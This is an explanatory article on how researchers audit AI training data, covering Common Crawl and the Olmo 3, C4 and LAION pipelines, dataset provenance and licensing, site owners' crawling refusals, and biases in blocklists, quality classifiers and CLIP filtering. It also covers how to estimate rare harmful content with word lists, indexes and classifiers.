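# Auditing AI training data: how researchers trace model behaviour and social harm to web sources and datasets

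## What web training data is and what it means to trace behaviour to it

Web training data is the text and images that AI developers collect from public web pages to train their models. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of one), comparing its prediction with the real text, and adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, to reduce the error. An image generator learns from pictures and their captions. Nobody writes explicit rules telling either system what a nurse looks like or which news outlets to trust, so what it produces on those subjects has to come from its training, and web pages make up a large part of the training data.

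Researchers use "dataset" and "corpus" interchangeably for such a collection. A dataset audit systematically examines what a training dataset contains, where the material came from and how it affects models. Auditors include both outsiders and employees of the developer that built the dataset.

Much of the raw material comes from Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has saved copies of web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Common Crawl put its November 2026 release at 2.2 billion pages. Baack (2024) reports in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, came from the archive. In interviews with Baack, Common Crawl's director preferred to call it an "academic sampling of the web", and staff rejected the description of it as a copy of the internet, which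 journalists and developers sometimes use.

### One page's path into a language model

Suppose a local clinic publishes a page introducing one of its nurses, with a few paragraphs and a photograph. The writer may have used an AI model to help. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.

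Links mostly determine whether Common Crawl's crawler, the program that visits and saves pages, fetches the clinic's page. Common Crawl scores each domain by harmonic centrality, which rises with the number of other domains that link to that domain, directly or through intermediaries; direct links count most. The crawler is more likely to visit a domain with a high score, and it saves more of that domain's pages. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, confirms that this score still guides the crawl. A small clinic will probably score low. Its owner can also refuse the crawler with a file called robots.txt, as the New York Times does.

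Developers seldom train on the raw archive, because it holds too much spam, duplication and abuse. They often keep their processing secret, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team started from 104 Common Crawl releases and extracted the main text from each page's code. Automatic rules and classifiers, called filters, then removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages without English text.

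The team then removed duplicate documents. It found exact copies by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from a document's text. It found near-copies, such as one article under two different page headers, with MinHash, a method that estimates how much two documents overlap. From each group of near-copies, it kept the document with the latest crawl date. If a recruitment site had copied the clinic's profile, the surviving record could therefore carry the recruitment site's address, and an auditor looking up the source would identify the wrong publisher.

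| Stage in Olmo 3's web pipeline | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Collected from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty made it through, though the starting count includes many captures of the same page.

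The last cut in the table comes from mixing, the choice of how much of each kind of material to use. Classifiers sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, where "quality" meant resemblance to a set of reference texts that included conversations with chatbots. To set the share of each topic, the team trained many very small models on different mixtures, measured their performance, and used the results to predict the best mixture. This greatly increased the share of science and software. Within a topic, the team could drop the lowest-scoring pages and repeat the highest-scoring ones up to seven times, so the clinic's page might be left out or used several times. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens. Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of them, and the rest came from academic papers, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedias. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report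 on a model with 20.7 trillion training tokens, describes much the same sequence of address filters, language filters, deduplication and quality classifiers.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses this mix. The clinic's page enters as a run of tokens among unrelated documents. *OPEN-1B* (2026), for example, describes a small model whose developers join documents end to end and cut the result into windows of 4,096 tokens. Training on each window changes the weights slightly, but the finished weights contain no list of the pages responsible for those changes. After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a shorter "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning.

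Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Olmo 3 first learned to imitate example answers, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. When a user asks about nurses, the reply comes from the model produced by all these stages. A commercial product may also run a live web search before it answers, in which case a sentence in the reply can come from a page that was never in the training data.

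Auditors have often worked on an older and much smaller text dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. Its creators took a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019, kept only English text and lines that ended in punctuation, and dropped any page containing a word on a list of obscenities. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted 1.1 billion English documents in the snapshot and 365 million after cleaning, containing 156 billion tokens.

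### An image and its alt text

The clinic's photograph can become training data for image models, with its alt text as a ready-made caption. Alt text is a short description that web authors can attach to an image. Screen readers speak it aloud, and browsers show it when the image fails to load. Here it might read "nurse at the front desk".

LAION, a German nonprofit, built the best-known public datasets of image-caption pairs. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how volunteers and researchers searched Common Crawl's records for image tags with alt text, downloaded the pictures, and discarded tiny files and captions under five characters. That left about 50 billion pairs, many with captions that had little to do with the picture. To remove these mismatches, they used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image and a text match.

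CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector) and one that does the same for a text. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). A batch of N pairs has N × N possible matches between an image and a text, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N real matches and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Cosine similarity is u·v / (|u||v|) for an image vector u and a text vector v, and it reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction. The LAION team dropped English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This removed about 90% of the material and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English captions (the subset LAION-2B). An earlier release,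 LAION-400M, used a cut-off of 0.3, according to *LAION-400M* (2021).

The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, trained it on subsets of LAION-5B. Two features of the LAION datasets complicate audits. First, LAION used CLIP to select their contents, but OpenAI never released CLIP's own training pairs, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes. Second, LAION distributes web addresses and captions, not pictures, so images disappear as sites change. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used a copy of that dataset collected in September 2022, which recovered 90.7% of the pairs.

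### The chain an audit tries to follow

A complete audit would connect four things: a source on the web, a dataset that includes it, the behaviour of a model trained on that dataset, and an effect on people. Almost no single piece of evidence connects all four. Dodge and colleagues found that Google's patent site supplies more of C4's tokens than any other website, which connects only a source to a dataset. Researchers who prompt an image generator repeatedly and find that it draws nurses as women have established the model's behaviour without examining its training data. They would have to study people to learn whether such images change anyone's view of nursing.

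Researchers use "bias" to mean a systematic skew in how a dataset or model represents or treats groups, but they measure that skew against different baselines. Suppose 90% of nurses are women. An image generator that shows nurses as women 90% of the time matches the workforce but is biased relative to an even split. If it shows women 99% of the time, it overrepresents them by both baselines. Readers therefore need to check which baseline each study used before comparing results.

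"Harm" covers several things. Representational harm means depicting a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or leaving it out. Dodge and colleagues apply the term to C4's wording, which is more positive in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" than in those that mention "Arab". Allocative harm means that someone loses a job, a loan or another concrete good. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023) also separates material that does harm by being in a dataset, such as a copyright violation, from material that may lead to harm later through a model. Its scheme for examining a dataset covers who appears in it, what content it holds, and how the two go together. A high count in that last category is a sign of possible harm to people, but does not show that the harm happened.

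### Three strengths of claim

Claims linking data to behaviour come in three strengths, and people often treat a weaker claim as if it were a stronger one. The example of the clinic's nurse can illustrate all three.

A claim about presence describes what a dataset contains. For example, a researcher might collect every image in a dataset whose caption contains "nurse", have people or a classifier label the apparent gender of those pictured, and report that most are women. If the labels are sound, this co-occurrence count is a fact about the dataset, whether or not anyone has trained a model on it.

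A researcher can also test for an association across many occupations. For each one, the researcher compares the share of women among training images whose captions name the job with the share among images a model generates when prompted with it. If the two shares, plotted against each other, fall close to a straight line, the data statistics predict the behaviour. Girrbach and colleagues, who say the connection had largely been "an assumption rather than a measurement", report that a linear fit on co-occurrences predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models. This is stronger evidence than a count of training images, but the same line could have another cause. Image generators usually contain a separate component that reads the prompt, and if its developers trained it on other web data with the same skew, the pattern could come from that data.

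To establish *causation*, the researcher changes the data and keeps everything else fixed. One model trains on the original dataset D, and an otherwise identical model trains on D′, in which half the nurse pictures show men. The effect is y(D′) − y(D), averaged over several runs because training involves random choices. If the share of women among generated nurses drops by much more than it ordinarily varies between runs, the change in the data caused the drop. This result applies only to that change in that kind of model, and other material in the dataset may also raise the share of women.

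Developers routinely run experiments of this form, though usually to improve test scores and not to study bias. For example, the Olmo 3 team chose its data mixture using small models with 30 million parameters (adjustable weights), while the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion. Ettinger and colleagues estimated that the computing time needed to reach the first finished reasoning version of that larger model cost about $2.75 million, which explains why few researchers retrain at full size. Those who use small models instead need separate evidence to show whether an effect carries over to a large one.

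### Why tracing is hard

Earlier language technology was easier to examine. In the 2010s, researchers could trace gender and racial associations in word embeddings, simple models that represent each word as a vector, to the text used to train them. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) says such work has become harder because models and datasets have grown and developers don't disclose what the data contains.

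A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 30,000 years to get through Olmo 3's pretraining mix, assuming about three-quarters of a word per token. Auditors therefore work with samples, keyword searches and classifiers, each of which introduces errors. Crawled pages also have no field for the author's nationality or the ethnicity of the person in a photograph, so auditors must infer them, often with another model that may have its own biases.

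Outsiders cannot directly inspect the training data of many of the most widely used systems because the developers keep it secret. Baack notes that OpenAI stopped disclosing its pretraining data with GPT-4, and Meta with Llama 2, and that both gave competition as the reason. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) points out that many other releases are only open-weight: anyone can download the model, but the data mixture, the filters and the order of training are often missing. Few models are open in the sense that matters for an audit, which is that outsiders can inspect their training data. Besides Olmo 3, they include Marin from Stanford, Apertus, K2-V2 and the older Pythia models, whose makers also published the exact order of the data. OPEN-1B's developers made the token stream fully reproducible. Most of what researchers can establish directly comes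 from studying models like these, and whether it holds for a closed commercial model is partly a guess.

Post-training makes it harder to trace a model's behaviour to web data, and openness only partly solves this problem. A model may learn from its pretraining data to associate nurses with women, then learn in post-training to use neutral wording such as "they". An auditor who compared the corpus with the finished assistant's answers would find no link, although the association might still appear in a story or a translation. An auditor could also wrongly attribute a habit to web data when the model learned it from a few thousand example answers in post-training.

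Some of the later material is synthetic, meaning that models wrote or rewrote it. By Ettinger and colleagues' own breakdown, synthetic text makes up more than half of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens. A small part is reasoning from Gemini, Google's closed model. An auditor can read all of that reasoning but has no way to find out which web pages it derives from.

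## Where the data comes from and what filtering removes

Developers often build public datasets by copying, merging and renaming older ones, and the record of where the material first came from gets lost. A provenance audit reconstructs that record. The auditor traces each chosen dataset back through its predecessors to the original websites, authors or AI models, and notes the source, licence, languages and country.

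### Following datasets back to their sources

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers and legal experts, has published several such audits. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections that experts picked because many developers use them. These datasets are all used for post-training, so the audit does not cover web corpora such as C4.

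Recording the licences took the most work. Annotators collected every licence listed for a dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and other hosting sites, then looked for one that the creators had attached to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. They sorted the licences by whether they allow commercial use, require credit, or require derived works to carry the same terms. Where several licences applied, they applied the strictest.

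Suppose a question-answering dataset is labelled with a permissive licence on Hugging Face. Its code repository shows that the licence covers only the software, and its paper shows that ChatGPT wrote the answers. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, so the annotators would class the dataset as non-commercial. This classification is a simplification because a third party who never agreed to those terms may not be bound by them.

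The hosting sites gave no licence for 69–72% of the datasets. Tracing the licences cut that share to about 30%. The licences that the sites did give were often wrong. Hugging Face's label was more permissive than the real licence for 27% of all the datasets, and GitHub's was for 29%. Contributors had often mistaken a code licence for a data licence.

To measure language coverage, Mahari and colleagues gave each country k a score

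S_k = Σ_l (p_kl × n_l),

where p_kl is the share of its people who speak language l and n_l is the number of datasets containing that language. If 60% of a country speaks a language found in 1,000 datasets and 50% speaks one found in 20, the country scores 610. English-speaking and Western European countries scored highest, and much of Africa, Asia and South America scored low. The score counts a dataset with ten sentences in a language the same as one with ten million.

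In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) extended the method to 3,916 datasets in 608 languages, released between 1990 and 2024. They also recorded the terms of use of each dataset's sources, which were far stricter than the licences on the datasets.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets traced | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
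| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Share of tokens or hours under such a licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Share of tokens or hours with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Concentration of creators by country (Gini coefficient) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

In the abstract, the share of restricted source content is "over 80%", slightly above the detailed figure for speech. These high percentages include any material with at least one restrictive source. For text, that source is often a model like ChatGPT, whose maker bars competitors from using its output. For speech and video, it is often YouTube, which supplies about 70% of the hours and whose terms prohibit outside crawling. The audit does not address whether a developer who ignores such terms breaks the law, which remains an open question.

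The Gini coefficient in the last row is a standard measure of inequality, which is 0 when every country has an equal share and approaches 1 when one country has everything. The number of countries and languages has risen steadily since 2013, but the coefficients for countries have not changed significantly. For languages, only the spread of text across language families became more even. Organisations in Africa and South America created less than 0.2% of the material in each medium. The audit assigned each dataset to the country where its creator has its headquarters, so the country figures show where dataset creators are based. For example, a collection of Swahili text published by a university in California would count towards the United States.

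### Which websites supply the text, and which now refuse

Tracing the sources of a web corpus starts with the URL of each page. Dodge and colleagues located the servers behind 175,000 C4 URLs and found 51.3% of them in the United States. India had 3.4% as many as the United States and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough guide to where a page was written, because many sites use servers abroad. A website's name can also mislead. Google's patent site, the largest single source in C4, includes machine translations of foreign patents, and around a tenth of its patents in the corpus come from offices that require a language other than English.

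Site owners can also withdraw their content. In *Consent in Crisis*, another study from the Data Provenance Initiative, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured how many had done so. They took the 2,000 domains that supply the most tokens to each of three corpora built from Common Crawl (C4 and the later RefinedWeb and Dolma), plus a random sample of 10,000 domains. For each domain, they retrieved monthly archived copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

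In the last of those years, the share of tokens in the three corpora that came from fully restricted domains rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%. Among C4's largest and most actively maintained sources, the share passed 28%. Terms of service restricted an estimated 45% of C4, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

"Fully restricted" here means that a site's robots.txt completely barred at least one of seven organisations. In C4's top domains, these bans covered 25.9% of tokens for OpenAI and 13.3% for Common Crawl. A developer who relied on Common Crawl would have lost about half the headline figure. The bans apply only to new crawling, so existing copies of C4 still contain the pages.

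Many website owners sent contradictory signals about crawling. Sites that supply 35% of the tokens in C4's top domains forbade crawling in their terms of service but did not restrict it in robots.txt, and crawlers routinely read only robots.txt. Other owners blocked crawler names that Anthropic says it does not use.

Because of these refusals, a crawler that obeys robots.txt will collect relatively less journalism and more pages from companies and shops. News sites, which made up half of the top domains but only 5% of the random sample, restricted the most. By April 2024, those in the top domains had closed 45% of their tokens to at least one of the organisations, up from 3% a year earlier.

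Later measurements count websites instead of tokens, so they are not directly comparable with the 2024 series. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of startups' websites, reviews research that found that rules against AI crawlers surged and then grew more slowly, while a small but rising number of sites explicitly allowed them. *terms.txt* (2026) cites web traffic data in which GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, is both the AI crawler that sites most often block by name and the one they most often allow by name. Licensing deals explain some of these permissions. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked its competitors'. As a result, companies crawling the web at the same time can now collect different data.

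Website owners are also starting to distinguish between uses of their content. In the 2025 data, about 6% of sites blocked the crawlers that fetch pages for AI search or to answer a user's question, not much more than the 4% that blocked Google Search. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has introduced a robots.txt line that lets owners state separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training. These blocks and preferences are only requests, and researchers who placed test files on their own servers found that some types of bot obeyed much more reliably than others. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a site's refusal that a closed model never trained on it.

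### Blocklists

Each filter in a developer's pipeline involves a judgement about which text is worth keeping. An auditor can run a filter on a collection and compare the text before and after. This comparison supports claims about which text is in the data, but not about how a model trained on it behaves.

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which drops any page containing a listed word. C4 uses a list originally compiled to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. The filter cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

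Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic in 2021. Only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. The team then asked which identity terms went together with removal, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(term and removal) / (P(term) × P(removal)) ].

The value is zero when a term and removal are unrelated, and positive when they occur together more often than by chance. Words for sexual orientation scored highest. When the team read a sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these documents were therefore ones the list's users wanted to remove, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage and dating.

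They also sorted documents by dialect, using a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and census data. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets may misjudge web pages, so the exact rates are uncertain. The blocklist is only a small part of the reason C4 has so little African American English. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and by the same figures it would make up only about 0.11% without the blocklist.

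In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran four filters on sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl release: the C4 blocklist, a list of slurs, and two classifiers trained to detect abusive language. The C4 list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The slur list flagged a smaller share of sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than cisgender people (5.7%), because it has no words specific to transgender people. These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they overstate how much ordinary text about either group the filters would remove.

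Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences, and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. Stranisci and colleagues had chosen many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them, so the figure is good evidence that the filters make many mistakes in difficult cases, but weaker evidence about their overall error rate.

### Classifiers that score quality

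Among the classifiers that score pages by their resemblance to reference texts, OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, from 2020, is the best studied. It was a logistic regression, which computes

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x records which words and short phrases a page contains. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit score near 1, and random Common Crawl pages score near 0. A low score reduced a page's chance of selection but did not rule it out.

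Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. They chose school newspapers because they could match each school's postcode to census data. Schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas got higher scores. With the other factors held constant, schools in an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points lower than schools in an entirely urban one, and scores rose by 1 point with each doubling of local home values. Together the factors explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

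Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, an article about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had statistically indistinguishable scores. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the exam question predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiner's grade did. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored badly. The classifier had learned to recognise the subjects and style of its reference texts, as its designers trained it to do, so the word "quality" overstates what it measures.

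In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on a wider range of writers. Six of the filters assessed quality and four detected whether a page was in English. The researchers found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location from it, and ran the filters on another page from the same site.

If a developer used a GPT-3-style classifier to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, home inspectors would lose 33% of their pages and estate agents 23%. Correspondents, game developers and historians would lose the smallest shares. Language filters were more likely to remove pages from Asia, even after researchers accounted for topic and length. One filter, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others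 contained local names that the software misidentified as foreign text.

Some results don't fit the idea that filters reward wealth and status. Lucy and colleagues expected organisations, with their editors and budgets, to score higher than individuals, but individuals scored higher on every filter. They found no significant link between a country's scores and its economic output, and only a small one between scores and the prestige of an occupation. Topic mattered most to the scores. They tested each filter alone, whereas developers apply several in sequence, so the combined effect could be larger or smaller.

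### CLIP scores for images

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited the kind of CLIP filtering that LAION used. They took 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool, a public collection that had not yet been filtered this way, and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores, as the collection's designers had done. Pairs whose captions contained words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" were kept less often than pairs whose captions contained other identity terms.

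To study faces, they ran Amazon's face recognition software on 100,000 of the images and analysed about 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. The software labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. The change follows from the pass rates:

ratio after = ratio before × (pass rate of men / pass rate of women).

Filtering raised the ratio of images of men to images of women from 1.421 to 1.639, so images of men were about 1.15 times as likely to pass. Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where a filter further reduces the share of a group already in the minority. Among children and teenagers, images of girls were both more common and more likely to pass, but from the age of 20 images of men generally were.

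Language had the strongest effect. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample before filtering. The filter kept 48% of them, compared with 30% of all pairs, which implies that English made up about 57% of what remained. OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so it gives captions in other languages low scores even when they are accurate.

The pattern did not hold consistently by race. Images that CLIP itself grouped with Asian faces had the lowest pass rate, and those it grouped with White faces had the second lowest, below Latino and Black faces. All these labels are guesses by software that is known to make errors. A low pass rate may also reflect the websites where a group's pictures appear, since some sites have careful alt text and others have none worth keeping. The audit shows that the filter changes who is in the dataset, but not why.

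### What developers gain from filtering

Models trained on filtered text usually do better on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), models trained on FineWeb, a filtered Common Crawl dataset of 15 trillion tokens, have outperformed those trained on C4, RefinedWeb, Dolma and several other datasets. A stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational. The usual cut-off leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original, and a looser one leaves 5.4 trillion.

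This classifier's developers asked a language model, Llama 3, to rate sample pages, then trained the small classifier to imitate those ratings. OpenAI had instead chosen reference texts for GPT-3. An auditor who wants to know why a page failed this classifier must therefore also examine Llama 3's judgements.

*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports a test of the same approach on Arabic. The developers filtered one collection with an educational classifier, which kept 136.9 billion words, and separately with a more lenient one, which kept 170.6 billion. They trained a small model on 25 billion tokens from each result, and the stricter filter gave higher accuracy across ten benchmarks. The experiment shows that the choice of filter affected test scores at small scale, but we cannot tell from it whose writing the classifier removed. A filter that selects for educational text also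 has a natural advantage on benchmarks that resemble school exams.

Strict filtering can also make models worse at later tasks, as it did in a 2021 experiment with the GPT-3 filter that Gururangan and colleagues cite. Researchers have separately tested how filtering affects measured bias by training models with and without the filter.

Some developers now use one filter in place of another. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open model, explains that its developers did not run their toxicity filter on FineWeb-Edu because they considered the educational classifier selective enough. They also filtered the model's data for consent and personal information.

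## Measuring harmful content in a dataset too large to read

An auditor who wants to know how much hate speech a dataset contains can count words from a list, search an index of the full text, run a classifier, or have people read a random sample. These methods can give very different answers for the same dataset, and all of them support only claims about what it contains.

### Word lists and full-text indexes

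*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a platform of the same name for counting and searching text in large datasets. The researchers ran it on ten datasets totalling 35 terabytes. The platform counts by dividing a dataset among many processors and adding up their results. A full set of analyses of C4 took about 47 hours on one large rented machine and cost an estimated $443.

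The team measured toxic language in two ways. It counted documents containing at least one term from a list of possibly offensive words. It also ran a classifier, trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter, on every sentence, and counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged any of its sentences.

| Dataset | Documents with a listed word | Documents with a flagged sentence |
|---|---|---|
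| C4 | 0.01% | 5.75% |
| OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) | 13.8% | 16.47% |
| RedPajama (web pages, books, code and papers) | 7.88% | 10.3% |
| S2ORC (academic papers) | 16.55% | 10.52% |
| LAION-2B (English captions) | 0.89% | 1.09% |

A second word list matches almost nothing in C4, which had already been filtered with a blocklist, but the classifier still flags one document in 17. The academic papers look like the most toxic material in the table when measured by word list, probably partly because they are long. The median paper has 4,538 tokens, compared with 227 for the median C4 page, and a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word or a wrongly flagged sentence. If a classifier wrongly flags one sentence in 1,000, it will flag about 1% of harmless pages with ten sentences, but 18% of harmless papers with 200 sentences.

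Word lists detect explicit abuse consistently and with little computation, but they miss hateful sentences made of ordinary words. They also count a slur aimed at someone the same as that slur in a news report, a court judgment, or the speech of group members who have reclaimed it.

Searching text in other languages adds further problems. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web text and searched it for slurs and insults from a multilingual dictionary. They had 75 terms for French, 53 for German and 24 for Italian, so a lower total for Italian would partly reflect a shorter list. In the Swiss German text, a term averaged 21 matches in a phrase search and 520 in a search that allowed for misspellings. Swiss German has no standard spelling, so a phrase search misses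 real uses, but allowing for misspellings also brings in unrelated words, such as "climax" in a search for "climat".

Auditors need an index to look up particular phrases, because scanning terabytes of text for every query would take far too long. A suffix array is an index that lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. A computer finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches, and their places in the list give the count. A suffix array is about six times the size of the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed form, common in genetics, that stores only every 32nd entry and recalculates the others when needed. This cut the index to 44% of the size of the text. The researchers indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50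 days on one machine, and can count a short string in it in under half a second.

These searches match only the exact words entered, so the auditor has to guess the wording. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) uses a language model to suggest related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" for "vicarious trauma", and searches for those too. On a standard set of test queries, this raised the share of relevant documents matched from 70% to 85%, though for the hardest tenth of queries the search still missed more than half. It also matched millions of documents for every couple of hundred relevant ones, so the system has to combine terms into narrower queries and use two more models to rank the results.

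A phrase search finds pages regardless of how they use the phrase. When Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched an educational web dataset for "vaccines cause autism", the top results included pages that promoted the claim, but also a parenting site and reports of court rulings that rejected it. Their search for a rude German phrase meaning "shut up" returned a parody wiki, a translation dictionary and a mug for sale.

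### Classifiers and the people who check them

A classifier can take the surrounding text into account. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort English web pages into safe, "topical" and "toxic". A history of riots is topical, and a page that promotes racial hatred is toxic. They applied these instructions to a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb.

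In C4, the model labelled 2.8% of pages as topical for hate and violence and 0.3% as toxic. In FineWeb, the figures were 3.5% and 0.3%. Roughly ten pages discussed hatred or violence for every one that promoted it, and a word count would not separate the two groups. The toxic share for hate and violence in raw Common Crawl was 0.2%, no higher than in the two filtered datasets. Altemir Marinas and colleagues report that earlier studies found hate speech on 2–6% of Common Crawl pages. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, since the earlier studies relied partly on keywords.

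To test the labels, two experts independently judged 491 pages. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For hate and violence, 73% of the pages the model flagged were toxic according to the experts (its precision), and it found 61% of the toxic pages (its recall). Mendu and colleagues attribute the weak results in this category to news reports that quote hateful statements without endorsing them.

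The result also depends on the model. Given the same instructions, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages across all types of harm, Google's Gemini 2 Flash found 55%, and a small version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. An auditor who repeats the study with another model could therefore report much less harmful content in the same dataset.

Classifiers can also be biased, as Díaz and colleagues warn. For example, researchers have found that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets label tweets in African American English as abusive at a substantially higher rate than other tweets. An auditor using such a classifier could mistake a dataset with more Black writers for a more hateful one.

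### The arithmetic of rare content

Even an accurate classifier gives misleading counts when harmful material is rare. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, 0.1% of them are hateful, and a classifier catches 90% of the hateful documents but wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,890,000 |
| Not flagged | 100,000 | 989,010,000 | 989,110,000 |
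| Total | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the 10.9 million flagged documents are hateful. An auditor who reported the flagged share, 1.09%, as the hate rate would give a figure almost eleven times the true rate.

If the auditor knows the classifier's error rates, they can recover the true rate. Let p be the true rate, s the share of hateful documents that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags. The flagged share q is then

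q = s·p + f·(1 − p), which gives p = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the example, p = (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The estimate of p is very sensitive to f, the share of harmless documents that the classifier wrongly flags. If f is really 1% but the auditor believes it is 0.9%, the formula gives 0.21%, about twice the true value. If the auditor believes it is 1.1%, the result is negative. A mistake about s matters much less, since using 80% instead of 90% still gives 0.11%. People would have to check about 38,000 harmless documents to measure f to within 0.1 percentage points, and even then the estimate of p could fall anywhere between roughly zero and 0.2%.

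Error rates also change from one collection to another. Mendu and colleagues chose test pages rich in harmful material, and 43 of the 491 (9%) were toxic for hate or violence. The model's precision of 73% and recall of 61% imply that it wrongly flagged about 2% of the non-toxic test pages. Yet it flagged only 0.2% of all the Common Crawl pages, so the formula gives an impossible true rate of about −3%. The model must wrongly flag a much smaller share of ordinary pages than of the test pages, so the test results can't be used to correct the count.

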